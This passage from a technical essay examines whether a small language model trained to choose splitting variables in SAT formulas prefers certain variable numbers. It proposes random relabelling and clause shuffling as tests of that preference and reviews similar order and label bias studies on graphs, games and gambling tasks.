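A model that has to choose which variable to split a logic formula on is given the formula without a list of options, so it has to find the candidates itself. Each variable's name in the formula is a number.

Erata and colleagues trained a small language model to choose variables in logic formulas, and one of their charts shows how high or low the chosen variables' numbers were. This is close to a test of index bias, but the choices could reflect either a preference for certain numbers or good judgment about the formula.

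### Satisfiability and its text format

These formulas consist of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "x4 is true or x2 is true". Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set so that every clause holds. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check hardware designs, and mathematicians have used them to prove theorems.

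Solvers usually read formulas in a text format from the early 1990s. In DIMACS's *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993), the variables are the numbers from 1 to n, a minus sign means "not", and a 0 ends each clause. Here is a small formula with four variables and five clauses:

```
p cnf 4 5
4 2 0
4 -2 3 0
-4 1 0
-4 -1 -3 0
1 2 3 0
```

The first line gives the number of variables and clauses. The next line means "x4 or x2". Variable 4 has the highest index but comes first in the clauses, and it appears four times. Variable 1 has the lowest index and first appears in the third clause. Reordering the clauses would change where the variables appear but not their indices, so index bias and position bias are separate here.

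### Splitting a formula in two

If a formula is too hard to solve directly, a program can pick a splitting variable and create two easier subproblems. This is what happens to the example when the program splits it on variable 4:

| Clause | If x4 is true | If x4 is false |
|---|---|---|
| x4 or x2 | satisfied | x2 |
| x4 or not x2 or x3 | satisfied | not x2 or x3 |
| not x4 or x1 | x1 | satisfied |
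| not x4 or not x1 or not x3 | not x1 or not x3 | satisfied |
| x1 or x2 or x3 | x1 or x2 or x3 | x1 or x2 or x3 |

In unit propagation, when a clause has only one alternative left, the solver must make that alternative true, which may shorten other clauses. If x4 is true, x1 must be true, so x3 must be false. If x4 is false, x2 must be true, so x3 must be true. In both cases every clause holds, and the solver doesn't need another guess.

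Variable 1 would have been a worse choice. Propagation resolves the whole formula if x1 is false, but if x1 is true, three clauses remain, each with at least two alternatives, and the solver has to split again.

In this example, the better choice is also the most frequent variable, has the highest number and comes first in the clauses. A model that answers "4" could have picked it for any of these reasons.

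*Cube and Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting hard formulas many times in this way. A cube is the set of decisions that leads to one subproblem, for instance "x4 true, x2 false". The first phase creates thousands or millions of cubes. In the second, an ordinary solver works through the subproblems, often on many computers at once.

In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used the method to settle an old question. They proved that every way of dividing the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups puts some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² in the same group. Their program created a million cubes, then split each one again, producing billions of subproblems. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

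Choosing good splitting variables is crucial. *Smart Cubing for Graph Search* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to set a variable to true and then to false, measure how much the formula simplifies each time, and combine the two results into a score. The program then chooses the variable with the highest score. How it measures simplification can greatly affect the computing time. Early experiments for *Schur Number Five* (2017) suggested that the problem would take many decades to compute, and a new measure was the key to reducing that time.

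The Pythagorean formula also shows that an index can carry information. Its variable 2520 stands for the number 2520, and it appears more often than any other variable because 2520 has unusually many divisors and therefore belongs to many Pythagorean triples.

### Training a small model to choose

Erata and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 4,332 examples from a much larger teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B.

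The second stage used pairs of better and worse choices. To create them, a search program tried out many sequences of splits on 60 training formulas, with 1,000 rounds per formula, guided by conventional rules for choosing variables. It gave each subproblem a reward,

$$R = \frac{\log(1+\varepsilon+u+e)}{\log(1+\varepsilon+u+e+d+c)}$$

where $u$ counts unit propagations, $e$ eliminated clauses, $d$ the solver's guesses and $c$ the contradictions it ran into. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents a division by zero. The reward is 1 if the solver needs no guesses and runs into no contradictions, and it falls towards 0 as these increase. The score of a split combines the rewards of its two subproblems:

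$$\text{score} = R_{\text{true}}\,R_{\text{false}} + R_{\text{true}} + R_{\text{false}}$$

The product favors balanced splits. Two subproblems with rewards of 0.6 each score 1.56, while rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 score only 1.47.

The researchers took the splits with the highest and lowest scores as the better and worse choices. The teacher wrote a justification for each without knowing which was which, and the small model learned to prefer the better one through direct preference optimization on 9,012 pairs. Neither the reward nor the score depends on a variable's number, so if this training created a preference for certain numbers, it must have done so indirectly, for instance because good splitting variables tended to have low numbers in the training formulas.

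In use, the model received the whole formula as text, with up to 600 variables and 1,000 clauses. The prompt asked for brief reasoning and one variable, written as (v, -v). It contained no example number that the model could have copied.

### How many formulas it solved

The test used 100 formulas from SAT competitions, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable. Each method of choosing variables had five runs per formula, with 30 minutes per run. The last column shows how many formulas were solved in at least one of the five runs.

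| Method of choosing | Solved per run, on average | Solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.8 | 46 |
| Qwen3-4B, first stage | 46.0 | 51 |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages | 47.4 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 42.8 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.8 | 50 |
| Random choice | 45.6 | 52 |
| Best conventional rule | 51.6 | 53 |

The conventional rule, called "unit", comes from the solver Z3. The trained model matches this rule and outperforms its teacher with five attempts, but Erata and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is clearly better with a single attempt.

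Random choice solved 52 formulas in five attempts, one fewer than the trained model. It also beat the untrained model, but that result may partly reflect time rather than the quality of the choices. The untrained model spent 39.5% of its time on deciding, compared with 9.4% for the trained model, which left it less time for solving.

The choice of variable probably made no difference on most of these formulas. An ordinary solver without any splitting solved about 58% of them within 1,000 seconds and failed to solve 34% in 24 hours. Because so many formulas were either easy or nearly impossible to solve, the totals are weak evidence of how well a model chooses, and no evidence of whether it favours certain numbers.

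### The histogram of chosen numbers

Erata and colleagues examined the variable numbers directly in one chart, labelled "positional bias". It is a histogram of the chosen variable's number divided by the total number of variables, for the first split of each formula. It covers only the fully trained model, over 100 formulas and five runs.

The paper does not describe the shape of this histogram, report an average or a statistical test, or draw any conclusion from it, including whether the model prefers low or high numbers. It has no such histogram for the untrained model, so it also doesn't show whether training changed the distribution.

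The label doesn't quite fit, either, because the chart shows variables' indices, regardless of where the variables appear in the text. If the indices in the first few clauses were well mixed, a model could strongly prefer variables from those clauses and the histogram wouldn't show it.

Dividing by the number of variables causes only a tiny shift here, but that number can mean either the highest variable number or the count of variables that appear. The two can differ because DIMACS allows a file to skip numbers and simplifying a formula can remove variables. Simplification left the Pythagorean formula with 3,745 of its 7,825 variables. Variable 2520 would have a normalised index of 0.32 with a divisor of 7,825 and 0.67 with a divisor of 3,745. With the smaller divisor, variable 7000 would have an index of 1.87. SAT Competition 2009's *Benchmark Submission Guidelines* require the first line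 to give the exact number of variables that appear, which should largely prevent this problem for the original formulas. The problem gets worse after the first split as more variables drop out, so restricting the chart to first splits was sensible.

Five runs on 100 formulas give 500 choices, but these are not 500 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose two runs on the same formula agree with probability $a$ and otherwise choose independently. For estimating the average index, $N$ choices from five runs per formula are then worth about

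$$\frac{N}{1+4a}$$

independent ones. The trained model's runs agreed 18.1% of the time, so its 500 choices are worth about 290. For the untrained model, whose runs agreed 70.4% of the time, the same number of choices would be worth only about 130.

The histogram also needs a baseline, because the best splitting variables might have low numbers. Random choice shows what a method that ignores both numbers and structure would pick, and the best conventional rule shows where useful variables tend to be. Both methods made first choices on the same 100 formulas, so the obvious comparison would have been to plot the numbers of the variables they chose next to those the model chose.

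### Frequent variables and ties

The paper's other measures of the first split cover many more methods. One is how often the chosen variable was among the 10% that appear in the most clauses. The others measure how much the choice varied between runs.

| Method of choosing | Among the most frequent 10% | Entropy, in bits | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79.0% | 0.55 | 70.4% |
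| Qwen3-4B, first stage only | 79.8% | 1.93 | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, second stage only | 81.7% | 0.59 | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, both stages | 78.8% | 1.78 | 18.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 89.8% | 1.13 | 44.0% |
| Best conventional rule | 85.6% | 0.23 | 87.6% |
| AlphaMapleSAT | 71.0% | 0.00 | 100.0% |
| Random choice | 73.6% | 2.31 | 0.4% |

The untrained model chose a variable in the top 10% by frequency 79% of the time. This is not strong evidence that it recognises frequent variables, because random choice did so 73.6% of the time, when one would expect about 10%. A few extremely frequent variables can't explain this gap, because the measure depends only on the ranking.

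Ties can. If every variable in a formula appears equally often, all of them share first place and any choice counts as one of the most frequent. Suppose this is true of a share $s$ of the formulas and the rest have no ties. Random choice then lands in the top 10% with probability

$$s + 0.1\,(1-s)$$

which equals 73.6% if $s$ is about 0.71. The same calculation for the top 25%, where random choice reached 80.4%, gives 0.74. Real formulas can also have partial ties, so these are rough figures, but ties must be very common. Another result confirms this. In at least half of the random choices, no variable in the formula was more frequent than the chosen one.

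Some formulas are designed so that all variables appear equally often, which makes frequency useless for choosing among them. Spence (2020), in *Short, difficult model counting benchmarks*, builds such formulas in rounds, each of which uses every variable exactly once. The test doesn't use these formulas.

Using the rough value of 0.71, we can estimate how often each method chose a variable in the top 10% on formulas without ties. Random choice would do so in 10% of cases, the small model in about 28% both before and after training, the best conventional rule in 51%, and the teacher in 65%. The models therefore seem to favor frequent variables, the larger one far more than the smaller. But these estimates depend on only about 30 formulas, and training the small model made practically no difference.

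The model's explanations of its choices add little. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 73.5% of 388 explanations by the trained model as mentioning how often variables appear. Two human experts agreed only moderately with the judge on the main category, and slightly less with each other. In a formula where all variables appear equally often, a model can call any of them "the most frequent" and be right. Erata and colleagues found the same preference in every language model they measured, so they don't attribute it to the training.

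Favoring frequent variables doesn't require understanding the formula, either. A model that copied a random number from the clauses would also favor them. In the small example above, 4 of the 13 numbers in the clauses (not counting the zeros) are variable 4, so this model would pick it 31% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four variables.

Two of the published explanations show how hard it is to find the real reason for a choice. In one, the model described a formula as highly symmetric, with groups of 144 variables all connected in the same way, and chose variable 9. If that description is right, many other variables would have been equally good, so the symmetry doesn't explain why the model chose 9. In the other, the model chose variable 52 because of a clause that contained only "not x52". This was a poor choice because the clause already forces x52 to be false,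 so splitting on it gains nothing. The model may have chosen it because the short clause stood out in the text.

### Why agreement between runs can't settle it

Agreement is the share of pairs of runs that chose the same first variable. Five runs on each formula form ten pairs, so 100 formulas give 1,000 comparisons. The runs matched in 704 comparisons for the untrained model, 181 for the trained model and 4 for random choice.

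Entropy measures the same thing in a different way. If a share $p_v$ of the five runs chose variable $v$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of the choices is 0 bits if all five runs chose the same variable and 2.32 bits if they chose five different ones. All the language models used the same sampling settings, so differences between them come from the models themselves. The first training stage made the choices far more varied. The second stage alone had almost no effect on variety.

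High self-agreement can come from a fixed habit as well as from a good rule, so the untrained model's 70.4% does not show that it follows a firm rule based on the formula's structure. A model that always answers "1" would reach 100%, and so would one that always takes the first variable in the text. The conventional rules, which are deterministic except when breaking ties, agreed with themselves 86% to 88% of the time. AlphaMapleSAT, a program that searches before it chooses, agreed with itself every time and still picked frequent variables slightly less often than random choice did.

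Low agreement between runs doesn't rule out an index bias either. A model with an extreme index bias, which picked at random from variables 1 to 6 whatever the formula, would agree across runs 16.7% of the time, with an average entropy of about 1.72 bits. Those values are very close to the trained model's 18.1% and 1.78 bits. A model that always chose well, picking at random from each formula's six best variables, would have exactly the same agreement and entropy as the biased model.

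The trained model can't be behaving exactly like either of these imaginary models. Its five runs chose five different variables on 43 formulas and the same variable on 6. Picking evenly from six variables would give five different choices on only about 9% of formulas, and the same choice five times on almost none. So the model chooses from a wider range of variables on some formulas than on others. That could reflect the formulas' structure, or a habit of picking certain numbers that is stronger on some formulas than on others.

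Variety seems to help when there are several attempts. Across 13 methods, those with less agreement tended to gain more from the extra runs, with a correlation of −0.83, which Erata and colleagues describe as an association, not a cause. The trained model solved 5.6 more formulas across five attempts than in an average run, while the best conventional rule solved 1.4 more. Random choice gained the most, at 6.4, so the extra solutions don't require good judgment.

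The first variable chosen often doesn't decide whether a run succeeds. The untrained model solved eight formulas in some runs but not in others, and for each of these formulas, at least one successful run and one failed run started with the same variable. Later choices and small differences in timing must have affected the outcome.

A researcher could test whether a model follows the formula's structure or the variables' numbers by renumbering the variables at random and checking whether the model still chooses the same variable under its new number.

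## Can the preference be separated from the structure of the problem?

Random renaming can separate a preference for certain numbers from good judgment, but a single fixed numbering usually can't, because people and programs rarely number things at random. If the important variables of a formula tend to have low numbers, a model that recognizes important variables will give much the same answers as a model that picks low numbers regardless of importance.

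### Why numbers carry information

A program that translates a problem into a logic formula has to number the variables, and the easiest way is to follow the layout of the problem. In *Effective Auxiliary Variables via Structured Reencoding*, Haberlandt, Green and Heule (2023) studied formulas about coloring the tiles of a grid. The numbers ran from the top left to the bottom right, so they showed roughly where each tile was.

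One program shortens formulas by adding auxiliary variables, each of which stands for a property of a group of original variables. It uses the variables' numbers only to break ties between equally good options. A solver took 38.7 seconds on one shortened formula. When the variables were numbered at random before shortening, it took 107.7 seconds, although the shortened formula was almost the same size.

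Much of this information was also in the clauses. When Haberlandt and colleagues ignored the variables' numbers and broke ties by how closely the clauses connect the variables, the solver needed 55.5 seconds. A model that follows the structure of a formula may therefore lose little when the variables are renumbered.

The original formula had 610 variables. The simplest way to number auxiliary variables is to continue from 611, which puts them after the main variables. A preference for low numbers would then be a preference for main variables. Favoring main variables isn't always wise, because adding one auxiliary variable cut the solving time from 591 seconds to 106.

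Conventional solvers can benefit from the numbering too. In the SAT competition of 2004, they did worse on industrial formulas after the organizers scrambled them. Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, suggest that solvers may make their first decisions in the order of the variables' numbers, which often reflects the structure of the original problem. *Actin* (2007) points to another cause. The solver MiniSAT always tries "false" first, and scrambling also swaps true and false for some variables, which changes the course of the search.

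The effect on newer solvers was smaller. Biere and Heule ran seven of them on 20 versions of each formula, including the original. On 299 industrial formulas, the solver CaDiCaL solved 154 in their original form and 145.8 on average over all versions. Reversing the clauses or moving them slightly reduced that number least, while the two worst versions both combined random renaming with random swaps of true and false. Scrambling had less effect on 200 formulas designed as puzzles or hard tests, where the best solver improved slightly, from 53 solved to 54.7.

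The usefulness of a low number therefore depends on where the formula comes from. Erata and colleagues tested mostly on random, mathematical and puzzle-like formulas, whose numbering may carry less information than that of industrial formulas.

The order of a list can be even more informative than the numbering of a formula. Song and Zhu (2026), in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, gave language models candidate solutions to knapsack problems, where the aim is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A search program had already sorted the candidates by value per unit of weight. The models did almost exactly as well as the program alone, and Song and Zhu think the models largely deferred to its ranking. In that case, choosing an early candidate was good judgment, or at least gave the same result. *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic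 Programs* (2022) notes that listing important clauses early can also help a solver.

### A model of the choice

Suppose each candidate $i$ has a structural score $s_i$, which says how good a choice it is, and a normalised index $z_i$ between 0 and 1. A simple model of the choice is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\alpha s_i + \beta z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\alpha s_j + \beta z_j)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the structure and $\beta$ is the weight of the number. If $\beta$ is zero, the numbers don't affect the choice, and if it is negative, the model is more likely to choose options with lower numbers. The formula has the same form as the rule that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities.

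Now take four variables with indices 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and scores 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so that lower numbers are always better. One model follows only the structure ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0$) and another only the numbers ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = -2$). Both choose the four variables with probabilities of 52%, 27%, 14% and 7%. Since $s_i = 1 - z_i$,

$$\alpha s_i + \beta z_i = \alpha + (\beta - \alpha)\,z_i$$

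and only the difference between $\beta$ and $\alpha$ affects the choices. No amount of data from this numbering can tell the two models apart.

Real numberings don't match merit this closely, so a researcher can estimate both weights with enough data. If $r$ is the correlation between score and index, estimating $\beta$ takes roughly $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many choices as it would with no correlation, or about five times as many when $r = 0.9$.

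A more serious problem is that nobody knows the right score. A researcher might count how often each variable appears, while the model responds to something else, such as the length of the clauses. If that feature tends to correlate with low index numbers, the estimate of $\beta$ will include its effect, and good judgment will look like index bias.

Random relabelling solves both problems because it assigns numbers to variables by chance, so on average the numbers are unrelated to every feature of the structure, including features that nobody has measured. It also provides an exact baseline. If a model ignores the numbers, the variable it picks is equally likely to carry any of them, even if all the good variables had low numbers in the original formula.

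### One formula, 24 numberings

In the small formula used earlier to explain splitting, variable 4 was the best choice. Swapping the names 1 and 4 makes the best variable number 1. The right-hand column shows the same formula after another renaming, which calls the best variable 3:

| Best variable is number 1 | Best variable is number 3 |
|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | x3 or x1 |
| x1 or not x2 or x3 | x3 or not x1 or x4 |
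| not x1 or x4 | not x3 or x2 |
| not x1 or not x4 or not x3 | not x3 or not x2 or not x4 |
| x4 or x2 or x3 | x2 or x1 or x4 |

A model that follows the structure answers "1" for the formula on the left and "3" for the one on the right, while a model that follows the index answers "1" for both.

There are 24 ways to give four names to four variables, and the best variable gets each number in six of them. Suppose a third model follows the index 30% of the time and the structure the rest of the time. Over all 24 renamings, the three models give these answers:

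| Answer | Follows structure | Follows index | Follows index 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 17.5% |

The mixed model answers "1" whenever it follows the index and in a quarter of the remaining cases, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. The calculation also works backwards. If $p$ is the share of answers that name the favored number and $n$ is the number of variables, the model follows the index in a share

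$$w = \frac{np - 1}{n - 1}$$

of its choices. Here that is (4 × 0.475 − 1)/3 = 0.3.

When the best variable is number 1, all three models always answer "1", so all three would get a perfect score on a test that used only such numberings. Over the 24 renamings, the mixed model finds the best variable 77.5% of the time and the index follower 25% of the time.

### A full test for logic formulas

Real formulas have too many variables to try every renaming, but a random sample is enough. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) states formally that reordering the variables, the clauses or both doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable. Renaming also leaves a split equally good, because the two subproblems are the same except for their variable names. The solving time can still change, as the competition results show, so a researcher should judge a split by a measure that names can't affect, such as how many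 variables unit propagation sets.

Renaming alone isn't enough, because it leaves every variable in the same place in the text. In the example, the best variable comes first in both versions, so a model that always takes the first variable it reads would seem to follow the structure. The test also has to shuffle the clauses, independently of the names:

| What the model follows | After renaming only | After shuffling clauses only |
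|---|---|---|
| Structure | same variable, new number | same variable |
| Low numbers | same number, usually a different variable | same variable |
| Place in the text | same variable, new number | usually a different variable |

Biere and Heule's scrambling program can make each of these changes separately, and it can also swap true and false for individual variables. It doesn't change the order within each clause. A test of language models should shuffle that order too, since the first variable in a clause may stand out. A researcher can estimate all the effects at once by adding a third term to the choice model for where each variable first appears.

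The researcher also needs to run the model several times on exactly the same text, because its choices can vary even when the formula stays the same. Repeated runs of Erata and colleagues' trained model agreed about 18% of the time. If its choices on the original and renamed versions agreed about as often, that would mean the names make little difference. Agreement of only 5% would show that they matter.

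Renaming the variables before every run also has a statistical advantage. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the variables' numbers, that choice gets a new random number each time, so repeated runs on the same formula no longer duplicate each other. The average normalised index of 500 choices would then be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.013. A model that answered "1" in 5% of cases, and otherwise chose without regard to the numbers, would average about 0.475, roughly two standard errors lower.

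Comparing the model with a conventional rule for choosing variables shows whether its preference for low numbers was justified in the original numbering. If both have an average index of 0.35 on the original formulas, useful variables probably tend to have low numbers. After renaming, the rule's average should rise to 0.5, unless it uses numbers to break ties. If the model's average also rises to 0.5, the numbers weren't the reason for its preference, but if it stays at 0.35, they were. Random choice should average 0.5 before and after renaming, so it is a useful check on the software.

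Variables tied for the highest frequency need a separate analysis. In the formulas of Erata and colleagues, an average of 63% of variables are tied this way, and in the median formula 99% are. When nearly all variables are tied, a model that looks for frequent ones has almost no basis for choosing, so any preference for certain numbers should show up most clearly. That preference may be harmless if it only breaks ties between equally good variables.

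### Where renaming can mislead

Variables that appear equally often can still play different roles, but some are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them gives the same formula. If a model picks one variable before renaming and an interchangeable one afterwards, both choices are equally good. The test should count any variable from the same interchangeable group as a match, because requiring the exact same variable would make the model look inconsistent.

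A preference for one number can be hard to detect when one candidate is much better than the other. Suppose a model chooses between two numbered candidates with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. Its preference adds 1 to the score of whichever candidate has the favored number. If the candidates are otherwise equally good, the one with the favored number wins 73% of the time. Swapping the numbers lowers its share to 27%, a change of 46 percentage points. If one candidate is better by 5 on the same scale, it wins 99.8% of the time with the favored number and 98.2% without it. A test on easy formulas could miss the bias, just as easy exams do.

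Renaming also removes information that a model may have good reason to use. If the main variables come first in most formulas, preferring low numbers is a sensible rule of thumb. A model that uses it will keep choosing low numbers after renaming, and its splits will get worse. This result would show that the model follows numbers, but not that its original choices were mistakes. To judge those choices, a researcher has to compare the quality of the model's splits on the original formulas with the quality of random splits and of splits chosen by the conventional rule.

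Partial scrambling can show what kind of information the model uses. Biere and Heule's program can limit how far each variable moves. With 600 variables and a limit of 1%, a variable can overtake only those within about six places ahead of it, so the main variables would still have low numbers. If this makes the model's splits much worse, the model depends on exact numbers. If the splits get worse only after full renaming, it probably uses the broad order. *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic Programs* warns that random reordering may remove one bias and introduce another. A single random order can favor one solver by luck, so a fair test needs many orders.

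### Renumbered graphs

Researchers have tried relabelling more often on graph problems than on logic formulas. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, like cities connected by roads, and its numbering is as arbitrary as a formula's.

In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) tested six models at temperature zero on 49 kinds of problem, with 100 graphs for each kind and ten random numberings of each graph. The models were two small Qwen models, two G1 models (versions of Qwen with extra training on graph problems) and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. The larger models without special training were the most robust.

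The clearest result comes from matching problems on graphs whose nodes form two groups, with edges only between the groups. In the original data, the nodes in one group were always numbered 1 to $x$, and the other group had the remaining numbers. Special training can teach a model to rely on this pattern. Performance dropped when random numbering removed it. Someone who tested the model only on the original numbering would conclude that it had become better at analyzing graphs.

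Relabelling changed the accuracy of the G1 models more than that of the ordinary Qwen models, but on problems with a numerical answer, the Qwen models' answers usually varied more between numberings. The G1 models get more problems right, so their accuracy can fall further when a learned shortcut stops working. Getting more problems right also makes their answers more stable, because a model that solves a problem correctly gives the same answer under every numbering. Herbst and colleagues attribute most of the G1 models' greater stability to better problem-solving, not to a general ability to ignore numbers.

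After each renaming, the researchers sorted the edges by number again. This avoided the separate effect of a shuffled list, but it also meant that nodes with low numbers still tended to come early. The experiment can therefore show that the numbering matters, but not whether the models respond to the numbers themselves or to where the nodes appear in the text.

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) renumbered the nodes and shuffled the edges at the same time. The larger G1 model's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A model with built-in graph-processing components that give the same results whatever the order of the nodes was robust to the change. Replacing the numbers with long hexadecimal codes made both models much less accurate. A preference for low numbers can't explain that drop, because the codes had no natural first or last,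 but the codes were also harder to read and neither model had seen them in training.

Unfamiliar names caused similar trouble in *GRAIN* (2026), where models had to find the shortest path through a graph. Open models did much worse when the nodes had random identifiers than when they had ordinary numbered names or meaningful words. Closed models did slightly worse with numbered names than with meaningful ones on real-world graphs. Most failures occurred while the models were translating the text into a graph, before they had to choose a path. A fall in accuracy after renaming is therefore weak evidence of index bias. A test should reuse the same numbers and change only which node gets which number, so that the text stays equally easy to read.

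Language models may not recognize a renumbered graph as the same graph. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, IsoBench, in which models compared pairs of graphs, including pairs that differed only in their numbering. When the graphs appeared as text, accuracy was close to chance, and the models tended to give a default answer. A model could choose consistently without this ability, since it is given only one numbering at a time. But the result makes it less likely that these models respond to a graph's structure rather than to the names of its nodes.

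### Games with reordered actions

With only two options, a researcher can test every combination of order, label and merit. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* with two classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They called the actions A and B and described only the points each pair of choices would earn. They varied which action came first, which letter stood for cooperation, and whether each player cared about its own points or the common total. This made 16 versions across the two games, and every model played each version 100 times.

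Each letter was the right answer equally often, and so was each position. A model that ignored both would therefore choose the first action 50% of the time and A 50% of the time. These are the shares in the Prisoner's Dilemma, calculated from the published choices, in percent:

| Model | First action, direct answer | A, direct answer | First action, with reasoning | A, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
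| GPT-3.5 | 83 | 33 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55 | 20 | 39 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 53 | 29 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 75 | 48 | 50 |

The four models had quite different preferences when they answered directly. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred the letter B, and position had little effect. GPT-4o strongly preferred the second action, and the letter had little effect. Llama always chose A when A came first and chose it half the time when B came first, so letter and position had equal influence. Reasoning removed nearly all of the letter preferences, but it left GPT-4o's preference for the second action unchanged and gave GPT-4 Turbo a moderate preference for the second action.

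These models are old, but the design is still good. If A had always come first, GPT-4 Turbo would have chosen the first action 25% of the time, and its preference for a letter would have looked like a strong preference for the second position.

### Gambling tasks

An experiment on repeated gambling has this weakness. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between Planet X and Planet Y to find gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition and saw the results of its earlier rounds. In one condition, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, so there was no reason to prefer either.

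In the first round, the models almost always chose planet X. At the lowest temperature, they rarely switched after that. In 97% of its games, DeepSeek chose the same planet in at least 80% of the rounds. The figure was 95% for Gemini and 90% for GPT-4.1. Averaging over many games can completely hide this persistence. In one setting at temperature 1, DeepSeek's choices were evenly split between X and Y overall, even though it tended to stick with one planet within each game.

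Wang and colleagues describe the first choice as an effect of order, but X always came before Y in the instructions, as it does in the alphabet. Swapping the planets in the instructions would show which order matters. When the planets differed, X was always the better one, paying off 75% of the time against 25% for Y. At the lowest temperature, Gemini chose X in 98% of rounds. It may have learned from the results that X was better, but a habit of starting with X and staying there would produce nearly the same percentage. Making Y the better planet in half of the games would have separated the two explanations.

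To analyze the choices, they fitted a two-option version of the choice model, with no term for letter or position:

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\tau\,(V_X - V_Y))}$$

$V_X$ and $V_Y$ are the values the model has learned for the planets, and $\tau$ controls how consistently it picks the planet with the higher value. Because both values start at zero, this rule predicts an even split in the first round, but the actual choices were uneven.

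The analysis also has trouble accounting for the models' persistence. It limited $\tau$ to at most 5, and the estimates were almost exactly at that limit. If X has a learned value of 0.25 and Y is still at zero, a $\tau$ of 5 gives X a probability of 78%. Yet at the lowest temperature, the models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of failures. Something other than learned value must have kept them on the same planet, and an analysis without a term for it will attribute the effect to the terms it does have. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a term for repeating earlier choices. A term for the letter or position would be just as useful.

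The Iowa Gambling Task has four decks of cards, A to D. In the standard version, the first two lose money in the long run and the last two make money, so a preference for a position can look like recklessness or good judgment. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rotates the two good decks through all six possible pairs of positions. Each position holds a good deck in three of the six arrangements, so a model that always picks the same position chooses good decks half the time overall, as it would by chance. This keeps a fixed position preference from distorting the average score, but measuring the preference would also require counting how often the model picks each position.

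Randomizing the list order in the materials search had the same benefit, because it removed any link between a material's number and its merit.

### The same problem in different words

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, kept the structure of a problem and changed its presentation in another way. They took knapsack problems, graph coloring and the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and retold them as everyday situations. Graph coloring, for example, became the task of planning as few birthday parties as possible without inviting former couples to the same one. They also inverted the rules in a way that left the best solution essentially unchanged. These are GPT-4o's results with one worked example and step-by-step reasoning, as the percentage of problems it solved optimally:

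| Problem | Textbook wording | Everyday wording | Inverted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| Knapsack | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Traveling salesman | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |

In inverted graph coloring, any two vertices of the same color must be connected. The researchers also swapped edges and missing edges, so the same coloring solves both versions, but GPT-4o solved almost none of the inverted problems. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode showed no consistent loss, although their accuracy still varied a lot between versions. The results show that a relabelling test has to keep the wording fixed, because a small change in the rules can have a much larger effect than any plausible index bias. The experiment didn't vary numbers or positions, so it doesn't measure their effect.

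The inverted knapsack could serve as a test of index bias. It asks for the least valuable items that together reach a minimum weight, which Duchnowski and colleagues set so that the best answer consists of exactly the items left out of the original knapsack. Each item therefore belongs in the answer to exactly one of the two versions. A model that judged the items correctly would pick each one once across both versions, whatever its number, while a model that preferred low numbers would tend to pick the low-numbered items twice and leave out the high-numbered ones both times.

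## Why do models develop these preferences?

Language models probably develop position preferences for several reasons. The way they process text gives early tokens extra influence, and their training text has uneven patterns. Later training can strengthen or weaken both effects. Some apparent preferences may be mistakes in reporting an option's number.

### How the causal mask favors early tokens

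A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens in proportions set by attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Nearly all chat models have a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the next word instead of predicting it.

Because of the causal mask, a model reading a list of five job applications processes the first without any information about the other four, but can use the first four when it processes the fifth. The model answers after the list ends, so its answer can draw on all five. Early tokens gain their advantage because masked attention is repeated over many layers.

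Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, it again takes a third from each, but by then half of the second token's content comes from the first. The first token's share of the last token rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three.

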